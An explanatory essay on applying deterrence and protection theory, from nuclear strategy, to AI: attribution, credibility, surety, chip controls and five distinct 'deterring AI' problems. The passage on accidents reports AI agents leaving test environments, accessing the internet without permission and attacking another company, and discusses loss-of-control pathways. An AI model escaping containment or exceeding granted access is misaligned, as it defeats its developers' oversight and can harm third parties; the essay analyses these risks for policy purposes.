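# Deterrence and protection for AI, a technology that is not a single weapon

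## What do deterrence and protection mean?

Deterrence is the practice of preventing an act by convincing whoever is considering it that they would lose more than they would gain. Parents and courts rely on it, but the formal theory developed around nuclear weapons. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had so far existed chiefly to win wars and would from then on exist chiefly to avert them, a remark quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Most of the original work dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, according to the Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory*. Even so, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) thought progress was slow, and wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that he could find no scientific literature on deterrence comparable to that on inflation or smog. Scholars have since extended the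 theory to terrorists and "rogue" states, and more recently to cyberspace and AI, according to Erica Lonergan (2025) in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

Protection means keeping something valuable safe from damage, theft or misuse. It overlaps with deterrence because a well-protected target discourages attackers, but protection can succeed even when it doesn't discourage anyone.

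### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to bring the two ideas into a single framework. People most often take from his work a distinction between two ways of discouraging an attack. As the lecture notes Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describe them, deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm after the attack, while deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that the attack will not succeed without losses far beyond what it would accept.

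Snyder had Europe in mind, where denial meant enough troops and tanks to stop a Soviet army from taking ground, and punishment meant nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Colonel Yamashita explains how the two affect an attacker's calculations differently. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker can only guess how much, and the defender may well hesitate to inflict it because the attacker can strike back with nuclear weapons. Denial would do the attacker much less damage, but the defender is almost sure to resist, and the attacker can estimate the losses from what is publicly known about the defending forces. Snyder did not think the distinction was perfectly sharp, since an army that holds a border also kills the people trying to cross it.

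The article *Beyond deterrence* points out that a government can demonstrate denial by showing its defences in exercises, but its will to punish is much harder to show. Imperfect defences can still deter if they make an attack look likely to fail or very expensive. But a strongly motivated attacker may accept bad odds, which is why strategists so often combine denial with a threat of punishment, according to a review in per Concordiam of a book on denial edited by Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger.

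Both kinds of deterrence differ from defence. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while a threat works only on someone who can choose and has something to lose. A secret defence may stop an attack, but it cannot deter one, because the attacker does not know about it.

### Credibility, and threats that leave something to chance

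Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes a threat or promise will be carried out. Some threats are credible without any effort. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that no one doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. It is harder to make a threat credible if the government might prefer not to carry it out when the time comes.

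One remedy is to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy can no longer count on it to do so. Schelling's modern example was Quemoy, a small island that the Chinese Nationalists held just off the Communist mainland. Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops there. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. American soldiers stationed on a European border similarly acted as a tripwire, because an invader could hardly avoid killing some of them.

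Against a nuclear-armed opponent, though, a government may be threatening something close to suicide, and a calm decision to carry that out is not believable even if the government has cut off its own retreat. Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. The government does something that makes a general war more likely, rather than promising to start one, and then only partly controls whether the war comes. If two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. The threat becomes much more convincing if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over.

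He saw limited war the same way. Western forces in Europe might lose a battle, but fighting it would still raise the risk that a false alarm or a misread move would start a larger war neither side had chosen. He pictured a series of tripwires, each attached to a device that may or may not go off, so that the danger grows as the invader advances. This kind of threat also leaves room for error. A government that threatens certain war and misjudges its opponent must either fight or lose face. If it has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can wait out the risk, with odds of nineteen to one that nothing happens. But the danger has to be real, so whoever makes such a threat accepts some chance of the war it is meant to prevent.

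### Deterring an act and compelling one

A threat can aim to stop somebody from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make somebody do something. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for the second kind, because "coercion" covers both. If I park my car across your road to deter you from driving on, you have to choose between stopping and hitting me. To make me move the car once it is there, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange and harder to make me believe.

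A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can always put off complying. It must also specify how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far. To compel, the threatener often has to start inflicting the pain and continue until the other side gives way, so it must be pain that the threatener can also bear.

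Schelling thought that making an opponent stop something already under way, such as a blockade or a programme of spy flights, had much of the character of compellence, although it sounds like deterrence. His reason was that the threatener has to move first and the opponent has to change course.

### What a threat needs in order to work

*Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories, lists four requirements for a deterrent threat. The defender must be able to impose the consequence and must communicate the threat. The adversary must find the threat credible and must conclude that it would lose more than it gained by acting. Lonergan adds that the defender must know what the adversary values, which is far from guaranteed when the two governments have different strategic traditions.

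Punishment also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Nuclear strategists could mostly take this for granted, because a missile can be traced to where it was launched. Even a nuclear device of unclear origin would leave investigators with few suspects, the political scientist Joseph Nye notes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016), because only nine states have such weapons and the isotopes in their materials are fairly well known. Trouble with attribution does not hinder denial, he argues, because denial works on any attacker, identified or not.

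The adversary must also be able to weigh consequences. People who cannot, such as small children, often do not respond to threats. Governments are more complicated because they consist of many organisations with different ideas of acceptable risk. Nye gives the example of Iran, where the Revolutionary Guards and the foreign ministry may see the same danger differently.

The last requirement, and the easiest to forget, is that the adversary must be better off complying. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with the unspoken assurance "and if you stop, I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. An enemy who believes an attack is coming regardless has a reason to strike sooner, which the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence can fail this way even without a threatened attack, as it did with Japan in 1941. The United States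 had embargoed exports to Japan, and in Nye's account Japanese leaders came to fear slow strangulation if they did nothing, which was part of why they risked attacking Pearl Harbor.

### A simple condition

All this fits into one line of arithmetic. A threat deters an attack when

s × G < C + a × c × P

The left side is what the attacker expects to gain, and the right side is what it expects to lose. The values below are invented to resemble a nuclear confrontation.

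| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.5 |
| G | Gain to the attacker if it succeeds | 100 |
| C | Cost of mounting the attack, whatever happens next | 5 |
| a | Chance that the defender correctly identifies the attacker | 0.95 |
| c | Chance that the defender, having identified the attacker, carries out the threat | 0.5 |
| P | Harm the punishment does to the attacker | 200 |

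The expected gain from the attack is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the expected loss is 5 + (0.95 × 0.5 × 200) = 100. The threat deters the attack because the expected loss is greater than the expected gain.

Credibility could fall from 0.5 to about 0.24, or attribution to 0.45, before the attack became worthwhile. A threat the attacker thinks is probably a bluff can therefore still work if the punishment is terrible enough. With denial alone and no punishment, the defender would have to push the chance of success below 0.05, stopping more than nineteen attacks in twenty. Denial and punishment also reinforce each other. If better defences halve the chance of success to 0.25, the credibility needed drops from 0.24 to about 0.11.

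Several similar conditions have been published. In Alexander George's version, which Yamashita reproduces, a threat works when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the further damage it risks and B its benefit. This version assumes that the aggressor either suffers retaliation or gets the benefit, but not both. The condition above allows both, and it separates the chance of being identified from the chance of being punished, which George combines in p. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, asks how a defender should divide its military resources between denial, which affects the odds of resisting an attack, and punishment, which affects how much the attacker suffers for it.

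Schaub (2009) describes the adversary as comparing the expected value of defiance with the expected value of compliance. The calculation so far has assumed that the adversary loses nothing by complying. To include assurance, let q be the probability the adversary assigns to being punished even if it complies. The condition for deterrence becomes s × G < C + (a × c − q) × P. With the numbers above, deterrence fails once q reaches 0.25, even if the defender is as strong and resolute as before, because the adversary no longer trusts that complying will spare it.

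These are the attacker's own estimates, and they may be wildly wrong. It is also not obvious that anyone treats a one per cent chance of national destruction as one hundredth as bad as certain destruction. Schelling used that sort of equivalence, but asked his readers to take it very flexibly.

### Mutual assured destruction and the limits on defence

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each nuclear rival can destroy the other even if struck first. This ability to retaliate after a surprise attack is called a secure second strike. Having many weapons is not enough, since a rival might destroy them on the ground. Governments therefore put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, in concrete silos, which are hard to destroy, and on lorries or trains, which can move. In the 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as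 the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry.

The size of the force needed for deterrence was disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) describes, with little sympathy, the theory of "minimum deterrence", which holds that if 500 hydrogen bombs can devastate the Soviet Union, it hardly matters that the Soviets might have 5,000. The theory is weak because deterrence depends on how many of the 500 would be left after the Soviets had used their 5,000.

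The same consideration explains why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own defences during the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in 1972, restricted each country's defences against the other's long-range missiles to two sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site. Even a modest defence could allow a country that struck first to escape retaliation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and its rival strikes first and destroys 900 of them. If the rival's defences can stop 100 warheads, they would have been almost useless against the full thousand, but they can stop all the warheads that remain.

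The rival sees this too. It can build more missiles, which defeats the point of the shield, or it can fire early in a crisis, before it loses the chance. Schelling had already warned that too great a capacity for surprise attack might tempt an opponent to strike first to avoid being disarmed. Leaving one's own cities exposed was, in effect, an assurance to the rival. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

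Under MAD, neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed, so threats to start one over a smaller matter are less credible, and each side may feel freer to fight at lower levels of violence. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Yamashita traces much of NATO's Cold War anxiety to it, because the Soviet Union had the stronger ground forces in Europe.

### Protection

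Nye names several kinds of protection, in a broad sense of the word, and each affects a different part of the condition above. Hardening makes a target more difficult to break into or destroy, as concrete does for a missile silo. An attack is then less likely to succeed and takes more resources to attempt. Redundancy means keeping spares so that losing one part does not stop the whole. A power company might stockpile extra generators and transformers, which is expensive. Resilience is the ability to keep working through an attack or failure and to recover from it. It can be cheap, as when navies keep teaching sailors to steer by the stars in case satellite navigation fails.

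Redundancy and resilience mainly reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Nye suggests that if Japan had better understood how well the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor, it might have judged the attack's likely gains and losses more accurately. Resilience also preserves a defender's ability to retaliate, so it supports deterrence by punishment as well as by denial.

Nuclear practice adds the idea of surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control at all times. Engineers call the aim "always/never", because a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Coded locks help achieve this, as do rules that no one may be alone with a warhead. Surety addresses accidents, theft and rogue officers, which threats against a foreign government do little to prevent.

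Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading to more owners. Its main instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. Export controls on specialised equipment support the treaty. With fewer owners, there are fewer governments to deter and fewer suspects after an attack. The Modern War Institute essay reduces nuclear security to controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. Surety and nonproliferation together cover most of that.

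### Entanglement and norms

Nye adds two more ways of dissuading an attacker, though he grants that purists will not want to call them deterrence. One is entanglement, where two parties depend on each other so much that a successful attack also hurts the attacker. Uribe and colleagues compare it to sharing a rowing boat, where nobody drills a hole under the other person's seat. In 2009 officers in China's People's Liberation Army urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank replied that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank.

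Entanglement raises C in the condition. The attacker is harmed even if no one identifies it or dares to retaliate. But North Korea trades little with the rest of the world and so has little to lose, and close trade did not prevent war in 1914. Nye replies that Europe's leaders in 1914 expected a short war with small losses, and that miscalculation can defeat any kind of deterrence.

Norms are shared expectations about what decent or responsible states do not do. They dissuade a government from acting when it believes the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. In a passage that Nye quotes, Snyder wrote that an aggressor may hold back out of conscience or, more probably, for fear of losing standing with uncommitted countries. Norms depend more on attribution than entanglement does. A government's own scruples operate whether or not anyone is looking, but others can shame it only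 if they can identify it as the culprit.

### Three terms from AI

The AI systems now in wide use are models, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lonergan writes that advanced models depend on algorithms with billions of adjustable numbers, large amounts of good data, and computing power. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

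## If AI is not a weapon, what is there to deter?

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent one recognisable act. A government that fires a nuclear weapon knows it has done so, and everyone else soon knows too. Using AI can mean many different acts. People use it every day to write letters and fix software, and armies and criminals often use the same models. Deterring the use of AI in general would make no more sense than deterring the use of electricity, so anyone who wants to apply deterrence theory to AI first has to say who they want to deter, and from doing what.

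### AI as a general-purpose technology

The comparison with nuclear weapons is nevertheless common. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, gives examples. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could go into a weapon. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, when asked how to regulate AI.

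The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued against this comparison for years. He wrote in *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that AI is software rather than hardware, and has more in common with the combustion engine or electricity than with a weapon. He therefore expected many overlapping competitions to develop it, with no clear line between civilian and military uses. Electricity is usually called a general-purpose technology because people build it into many other technologies across the economy. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe write that such technologies spread very widely, leave room for continual improvement and combine well with other technologies. They complain that much research on military innovation treats AI as a narrow advance, like the aircraft carrier.

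In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz thought it was a mistake to ask what test result would convince him that AI was the next nuclear weapon or stealth bomber. A general-purpose technology strengthens a country directly, by letting its armed forces do new things, and indirectly, by making the country richer so that it can spend more on its military. To keep a rival from gaining military strength through electricity, a government would have had to stop the rival from electrifying at all.

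Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, makes a similar argument from the Industrial Revolution, when countries rose and fell according to how fast they industrialised. In an interview with the Carnegie Council in about 2024, he also rejected the phrase "arms race". He said that companies and countries were competing hard over AI, but that the American armed forces were spending only about 1 per cent of their budget on it. The Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to about 3 per cent. The Pentagon could no longer direct a technology like AI and had to bring it in from companies.

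### Nuclear weapons and AI, feature by feature

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn base their case against the nuclear analogy on three differences. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to keep from others, and gains strategic value gradually. Other critics have added more differences, and each one complicates a different part of deterrence.

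| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Warheads and missiles are objects that rivals can count | No agreed unit of strength | Judging a rival's capability, and whether it has complied |
| Copying | Each weapon needs scarce material | Anyone who has the weights can copy the model | Denial, and the number of parties to deter |
| Tracing | Few possible culprits | Many possible culprits | Attribution |
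| Ownership | States | Mostly companies | Whom a threat has to reach |
| Threshold | A state has the bomb or it doesn't | Ability grows gradually | Where to draw a red line |
| Use | States hold them in reserve | People use it every day | Whether a threat against use is believable |
| Effects | Unmistakable | Often hidden or slow | Knowing when to respond |

Nuclear rivals need a rough idea of how many weapons would survive a first strike, and they can get one because silos and submarines are physical objects that can be counted. With AI, it isn't clear what to count. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* mentions research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and the number of military systems that use AI, and concludes that a clever selection of these measures can support any story. Chips are easier to count, but their number doesn't show what the models trained on them can do. This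 uncertainty weakens assurances as well as threats, because a promise to hold back if the other side stops is useful only if the threatener can verify that it has stopped.

Horowitz and Kahn base much of their argument on how hard it is to stop others from copying AI. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and states that control these can refuse to supply them. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this bottleneck will last. Smugglers have already taken Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as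 essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. A finished AI model is also software, and its owner usually makes money by distributing it.

Wide distribution also makes attacks harder to attribute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that attacks made with AI may be difficult to trace, which could tempt an adversary who expects to stay anonymous. In the invented example from the previous section, the attacker expected to gain 50 and lose 100, including a fixed 5 for mounting the attack. If the chance of identifying the attacker drops from 0.95 to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 5 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 200) = 25, and the attack becomes worthwhile even though the threatened punishment is unchanged.

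Participants at a workshop reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) contrasted nuclear technology, which governments developed and guarded, with AI research, which companies drive for commercial reasons. Lonergan points out that companies might be the targets of a deterrent threat or the means of carrying one out, and that in either case their interests may differ from their government's. While a threat to destroy cities is addressed to the people who decide on war, a threat meant to change what a foreign company trains has to work through its government or through something the company itself cares about, such as its supply of chips.

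Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that acquiring even a crude, old one changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a sign of how much importance governments attach to crossing that threshold. The value of AI, like that of engines or machine guns, depends on how well it performs. Some people hope to draw a line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that the definitions keep moving. People once thought a computer that could beat them at chess would be intelligent, but after one did, they called it programming. The same happened with the board game Go.

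To forbid a future capability, a government would have to describe it in advance and know what signs to look for. Lonergan doubts anyone can do either well. She adds that building a capability is not the same as getting an army to use it effectively. In Perry World House's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other.

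A threat to punish any use of AI is hard to believe because AI is in everyday use. A government that made such a threat would be threatening its own companies and most of its trading partners. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have not been used in war since 1945, so any use would break a long record and be noticed at once. Threats against narrower uses of AI are more promising. Lonergan notes that great powers have had little success deterring hacking in general but more success deterring particular attacks in particular situations, and she expects something similar with military AI.

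AI's effects are also harder to see. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes AGI as a "non-kinetic" technology, one that does no physical damage until someone connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Bystanders cannot see it at work, and she argues that arms control has depended on tests, quantities or uses that others could observe. In her comparison, aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission led to treaties and often to inspectors or international agencies, while the internet led to voluntary rules and industrial automation to no international controls.

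Her two groups are less tidy than that suggests. Radio is on her non-kinetic list, yet governments have coordinated it through the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865. She can cite only a political declaration for autonomous weapons, which are on her kinetic list. Still, the record gives little reason to expect a treaty on AGI any time soon, and undetected acts are hard to punish.

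Some harm from AI may never arrive as a single event. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear attack, because disruption would spread through social systems in complex ways that are hard to predict. A government might then never be able to say that someone had crossed a red line. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that because AI has had no Hiroshima, leaders must build support for strict controls while the danger still seems abstract to most people.

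### Command and surety

In War on the Rocks in September 2026, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Their decisions about whether to release a model could also harm millions of people, although the harm would come later and through whoever misused the model. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person.

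She thinks it fails on restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an order that would break the laws of war, whereas company executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Amodei himself has called for government intervention to stop companies from deploying risky models.

Her other comparison is with nuclear surety. Nuclear states keep warheads in military custody and build systems to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies depend on rapid, widespread distribution. Gibbons credits the companies with some modest precautions. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted users so that they could repair software weaknesses. But she argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they ought to have the same surety as nuclear weapons. She is unsure whether that is still possible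 now that the models have spread so far.

Part of the difficulty is that a company can have custody of an AI model without controlling how it is used. The company can keep the model's weights on guarded computers, let millions of people use the model over the internet, and not know what most of them are doing with it. A warhead needs one order, perhaps once in its lifetime, so guards can concentrate on preventing the wrong person from giving it. To control how its model is used, a company would have to check every request, including ones that look harmless but form part of something harmful. If it publishes the weights, as some developers do, it gives up custody for good because it cannot recall the copies.

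### What the nuclear comparison gets right

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They accept that AI resembles electricity in its range of uses, but they think this comparison understates the danger. They instead compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are also "dual-use", meaning they have civilian and military applications. They argue that AI, like those technologies, will contribute a great deal to national power and could also help someone cause mass destruction. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members had limited expertise but killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in a 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. With help from AI, a similar group might do far worse.

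The comparison with biology avoids several objections to the nuclear one, because microbes copy themselves, private companies work with them, and laboratories use them every day for good purposes. But biology is a less encouraging precedent. Dumbacher notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has only limited means of enforcement, and this is largely because counting and inspecting are difficult.

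Chips are the best argument for keeping some of the nuclear comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds AI and nuclear weapons more different than alike, but notes that both depend on finite physical inputs. A bomb-maker needs centrifuges to enrich uranium or a plant to extract plutonium, and a developer of advanced models needs large amounts of computing hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips much as they track nuclear material, so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot obtain them. Even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that this cannot stop the technology from spreading, a delay may be worthwhile. They say that export controls gain time, and that the important question is how to use it.

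The two camps are also partly talking about different things. Horowitz and Kahn are mainly describing AI as it existed when they wrote in 2025. They concede that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven idea, could give its builder a lasting advantage. AI would then have something like the all-or-nothing value of a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, rather than as merely another weapon. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, takes a position between them. He thinks AGI will leave the great powers as vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons as before, but could put the means of mass destruction within reach of many more people.

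Even if the nuclear precedent fitted AI, it might also prove less than it seems to. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval recounts that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo. Treaties and deterrence presumably helped, but so did cost, American pressure and luck, and AI may be cheaper to acquire than a bomb. The podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

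The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology is convincing against attempts to deter AI as a whole, but less so against attempts to deter particular acts. Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safe practice in a widely used technology. That should help prevent accidents, but it would do little to stop a government that wants a capability because it is dangerous.

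### Five problems in place of one

The phrase "deterring AI" covers at least five problems, which involve different actors and call for different remedies.

The most familiar thing to deter is a hostile act carried out with AI, in which a government, criminal group or individual uses it to attack something else, such as a power grid. Governments usually borrow from cyber deterrence, combining better defences with threats of punishment, and from nonproliferation when they worry about terrorists. They want to prevent the attack, and AI is only the tool, but it can make deterrence much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sabotage like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, used to require the skills of a state. If AI makes such attacks easier, there will be more potential attackers, and some will have little that a government can threaten.

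A rival's bid for dominance through AI is different because nobody has attacked anyone yet. A state, or a company backed by one, is doing research that worries its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the doctrine of mutual assured destruction into mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals expect to sabotage any such bid. Another precedent is preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in this way in the early 1960s. Since several developers are already working towards superintelligence, a threat to make them stop would be closer to what Schelling called compellence than to deterrence. It would need a deadline and a clear account of what counts as stopping.

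In attacks on AI facilities, AI is the target. The attacker might be a foreign state, a terrorist group or a lone saboteur, and the usual models are the protection of power stations and other essential infrastructure, backed by the threat of retaliation. Older theory needs the least adjustment here, because a data centre has an address and an owner, and a missile strike on one would be easy to detect. But a government might launch the same strike to stop another's bid for dominance. Protecting data centres from terrorists also makes them harder for rivals to sabotage, much as missile defences in the Cold War weakened the other side's ability to retaliate.

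The people who steal models include spies, criminals and employees who sell secrets. To stop them, governments and companies borrow from counterintelligence and from the rules for guarding nuclear material. But an owner can find stolen plutonium missing from the inventory, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. A thief who gets caught can also return one copy and keep another. Punishment might deter other thieves, but it cannot undo the loss, so protection depends mostly on denial, which means preventing the theft, and in particular on securing model weights.

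Accidents and loss of control differ from the other risks because the AI system does serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. The borrowed doctrine is surety, along with ordinary safety engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control. Somebody might deliberately release a dangerous system, which is a hostile act that threats might discourage. Automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards. Or people might hand over decisions little by little, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer manage without AI. In that last case, there may be no single decision that would justify a threat.

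### Why threats do not prevent accidents

According to Gibbons, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. She concludes that OpenAI had not done enough to contain them. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported that models left test environments and accessed the internet without permission.

No threat against OpenAI could have deterred the breakout itself, because it was an accident that nobody there had decided on. Schelling argued that a threat needs someone who can choose and has something to lose, which makes it hard to threaten the AI system instead. Developers do not reliably know what an advanced system is pursuing, so they would not know what to threaten. A system that had misunderstood its task would also have no reason to behave differently if threatened.

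Andreas Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the AI race as a case of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. In Schelling's example, a man rocks a boat to make his companion row, and he will stop once the companion does. Companies racing to build more powerful AI may be creating just as much danger, but they have attached no demand to it, so nobody can make them stop by giving in.

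Carelessness is another matter, because people do choose it. Suppose a developer could save an amount B by skipping a safety test, and that skipping it would raise the chance of an accident by r. If the developer would have to pay L after an accident, skipping the test is worthwhile only when

B > r × a × c × L

where a is now the chance that investigators establish the developer's fault and c is the chance that a court or regulator then makes it pay. Say that the test costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. If blame and payment are certain, skipping the test has an expected cost of $200 million, so a developer that cares only about money will run it.

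This does not work for the largest accidents. If the company is worth only $2 billion, it cannot pay more than that, and the expected cost of skipping the test falls to $20 million, so the company saves money by skipping it. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. After a sufficiently bad accident, there might not even be a functioning court. A regulator can avoid these problems by punishing the carelessness before any harm occurs. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing the missing test, a fine of a little over $100 million would be enough, and the company could pay it.

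But competition discourages delay, because a developer has more to lose by waiting when a rival is close behind. Miles Brundage, also in the Perry World House collection, warns that rapid AGI development is already leading developers to cut corners. Governments may accept even greater risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of about three in a million that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. A regulator can fine a company for such recklessness, but if a government is running the project, the only outsiders with much power to threaten it are other governments.

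## What does AI inside armed forces do to the deterrents that already exist?

Governments threaten one another mainly with armed forces, and those forces are building AI into the work that supports their weapons. Lonergan divides the military uses into four groups: analysing intelligence, advising commanders, guiding weapons such as drones, and attacking or defending computer networks. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the US Department of Defense has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran. AI may help armed forces find targets sooner and decide faster with the same missiles and ships, and rivals have trouble judging either improvement from outside.

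### Showing off an algorithm

A government can make rivals fear a missile by parading it through the capital or firing it into the sea while they track the flight. Targeting software is much harder to demonstrate. A film of a drone hitting a tank doesn't show whether a person was steering, or whether the drone could do the same in fog. Lonergan points out that even the engineers who build advanced models struggle to trace why a model gave a particular answer, so foreign observers have little chance of judging how good it is.

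The government could be more convincing if it disclosed how the software works, but the rival might then learn to beat it. Suppose the software recognises mobile missile launchers by their outline. A rival that knew this could change the outline with poles and canvas. Lonergan thinks this incentive for secrecy, together with AI's opacity, makes it especially hard to signal these capabilities by revealing or brandishing them. Armies have always kept secrets about their equipment, but an advantage in software may disappear once the enemy has studied it, while a tank remains dangerous.

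Secrecy does the most damage to deterrence by denial, which works only if rivals know about the defence. A government could show what its AI can do in an exercise while hiding how it works, though rivals might suspect it of staging the results. Real fighting is more persuasive. James Fearon, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russia's advance, and other armies could watch both wars.

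Hidden strength also makes it harder for governments to agree on which of them would win, and that disagreement can cause a war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives them more than 40. One country then secretly adopts AI targeting and comes to believe that it would win three times out of four. It now expects 75 − 10 = 65 from fighting and won't settle for less. Its rival doesn't know about the change and still wants at least 40. Together they want at least 105, but the territory is worth only 100. The first country could show its rival the software to persuade it to accept less, but it would risk losing the advantage.

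Rivals also have to guess what a model is for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make civilian and military strength hard to tell apart because they are so easy to move from one job to another. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help army medics on the battlefield, and software that plans a company's deliveries could plan an army's. Even a rival that had studied the model might not know what it could do after further training on military data.

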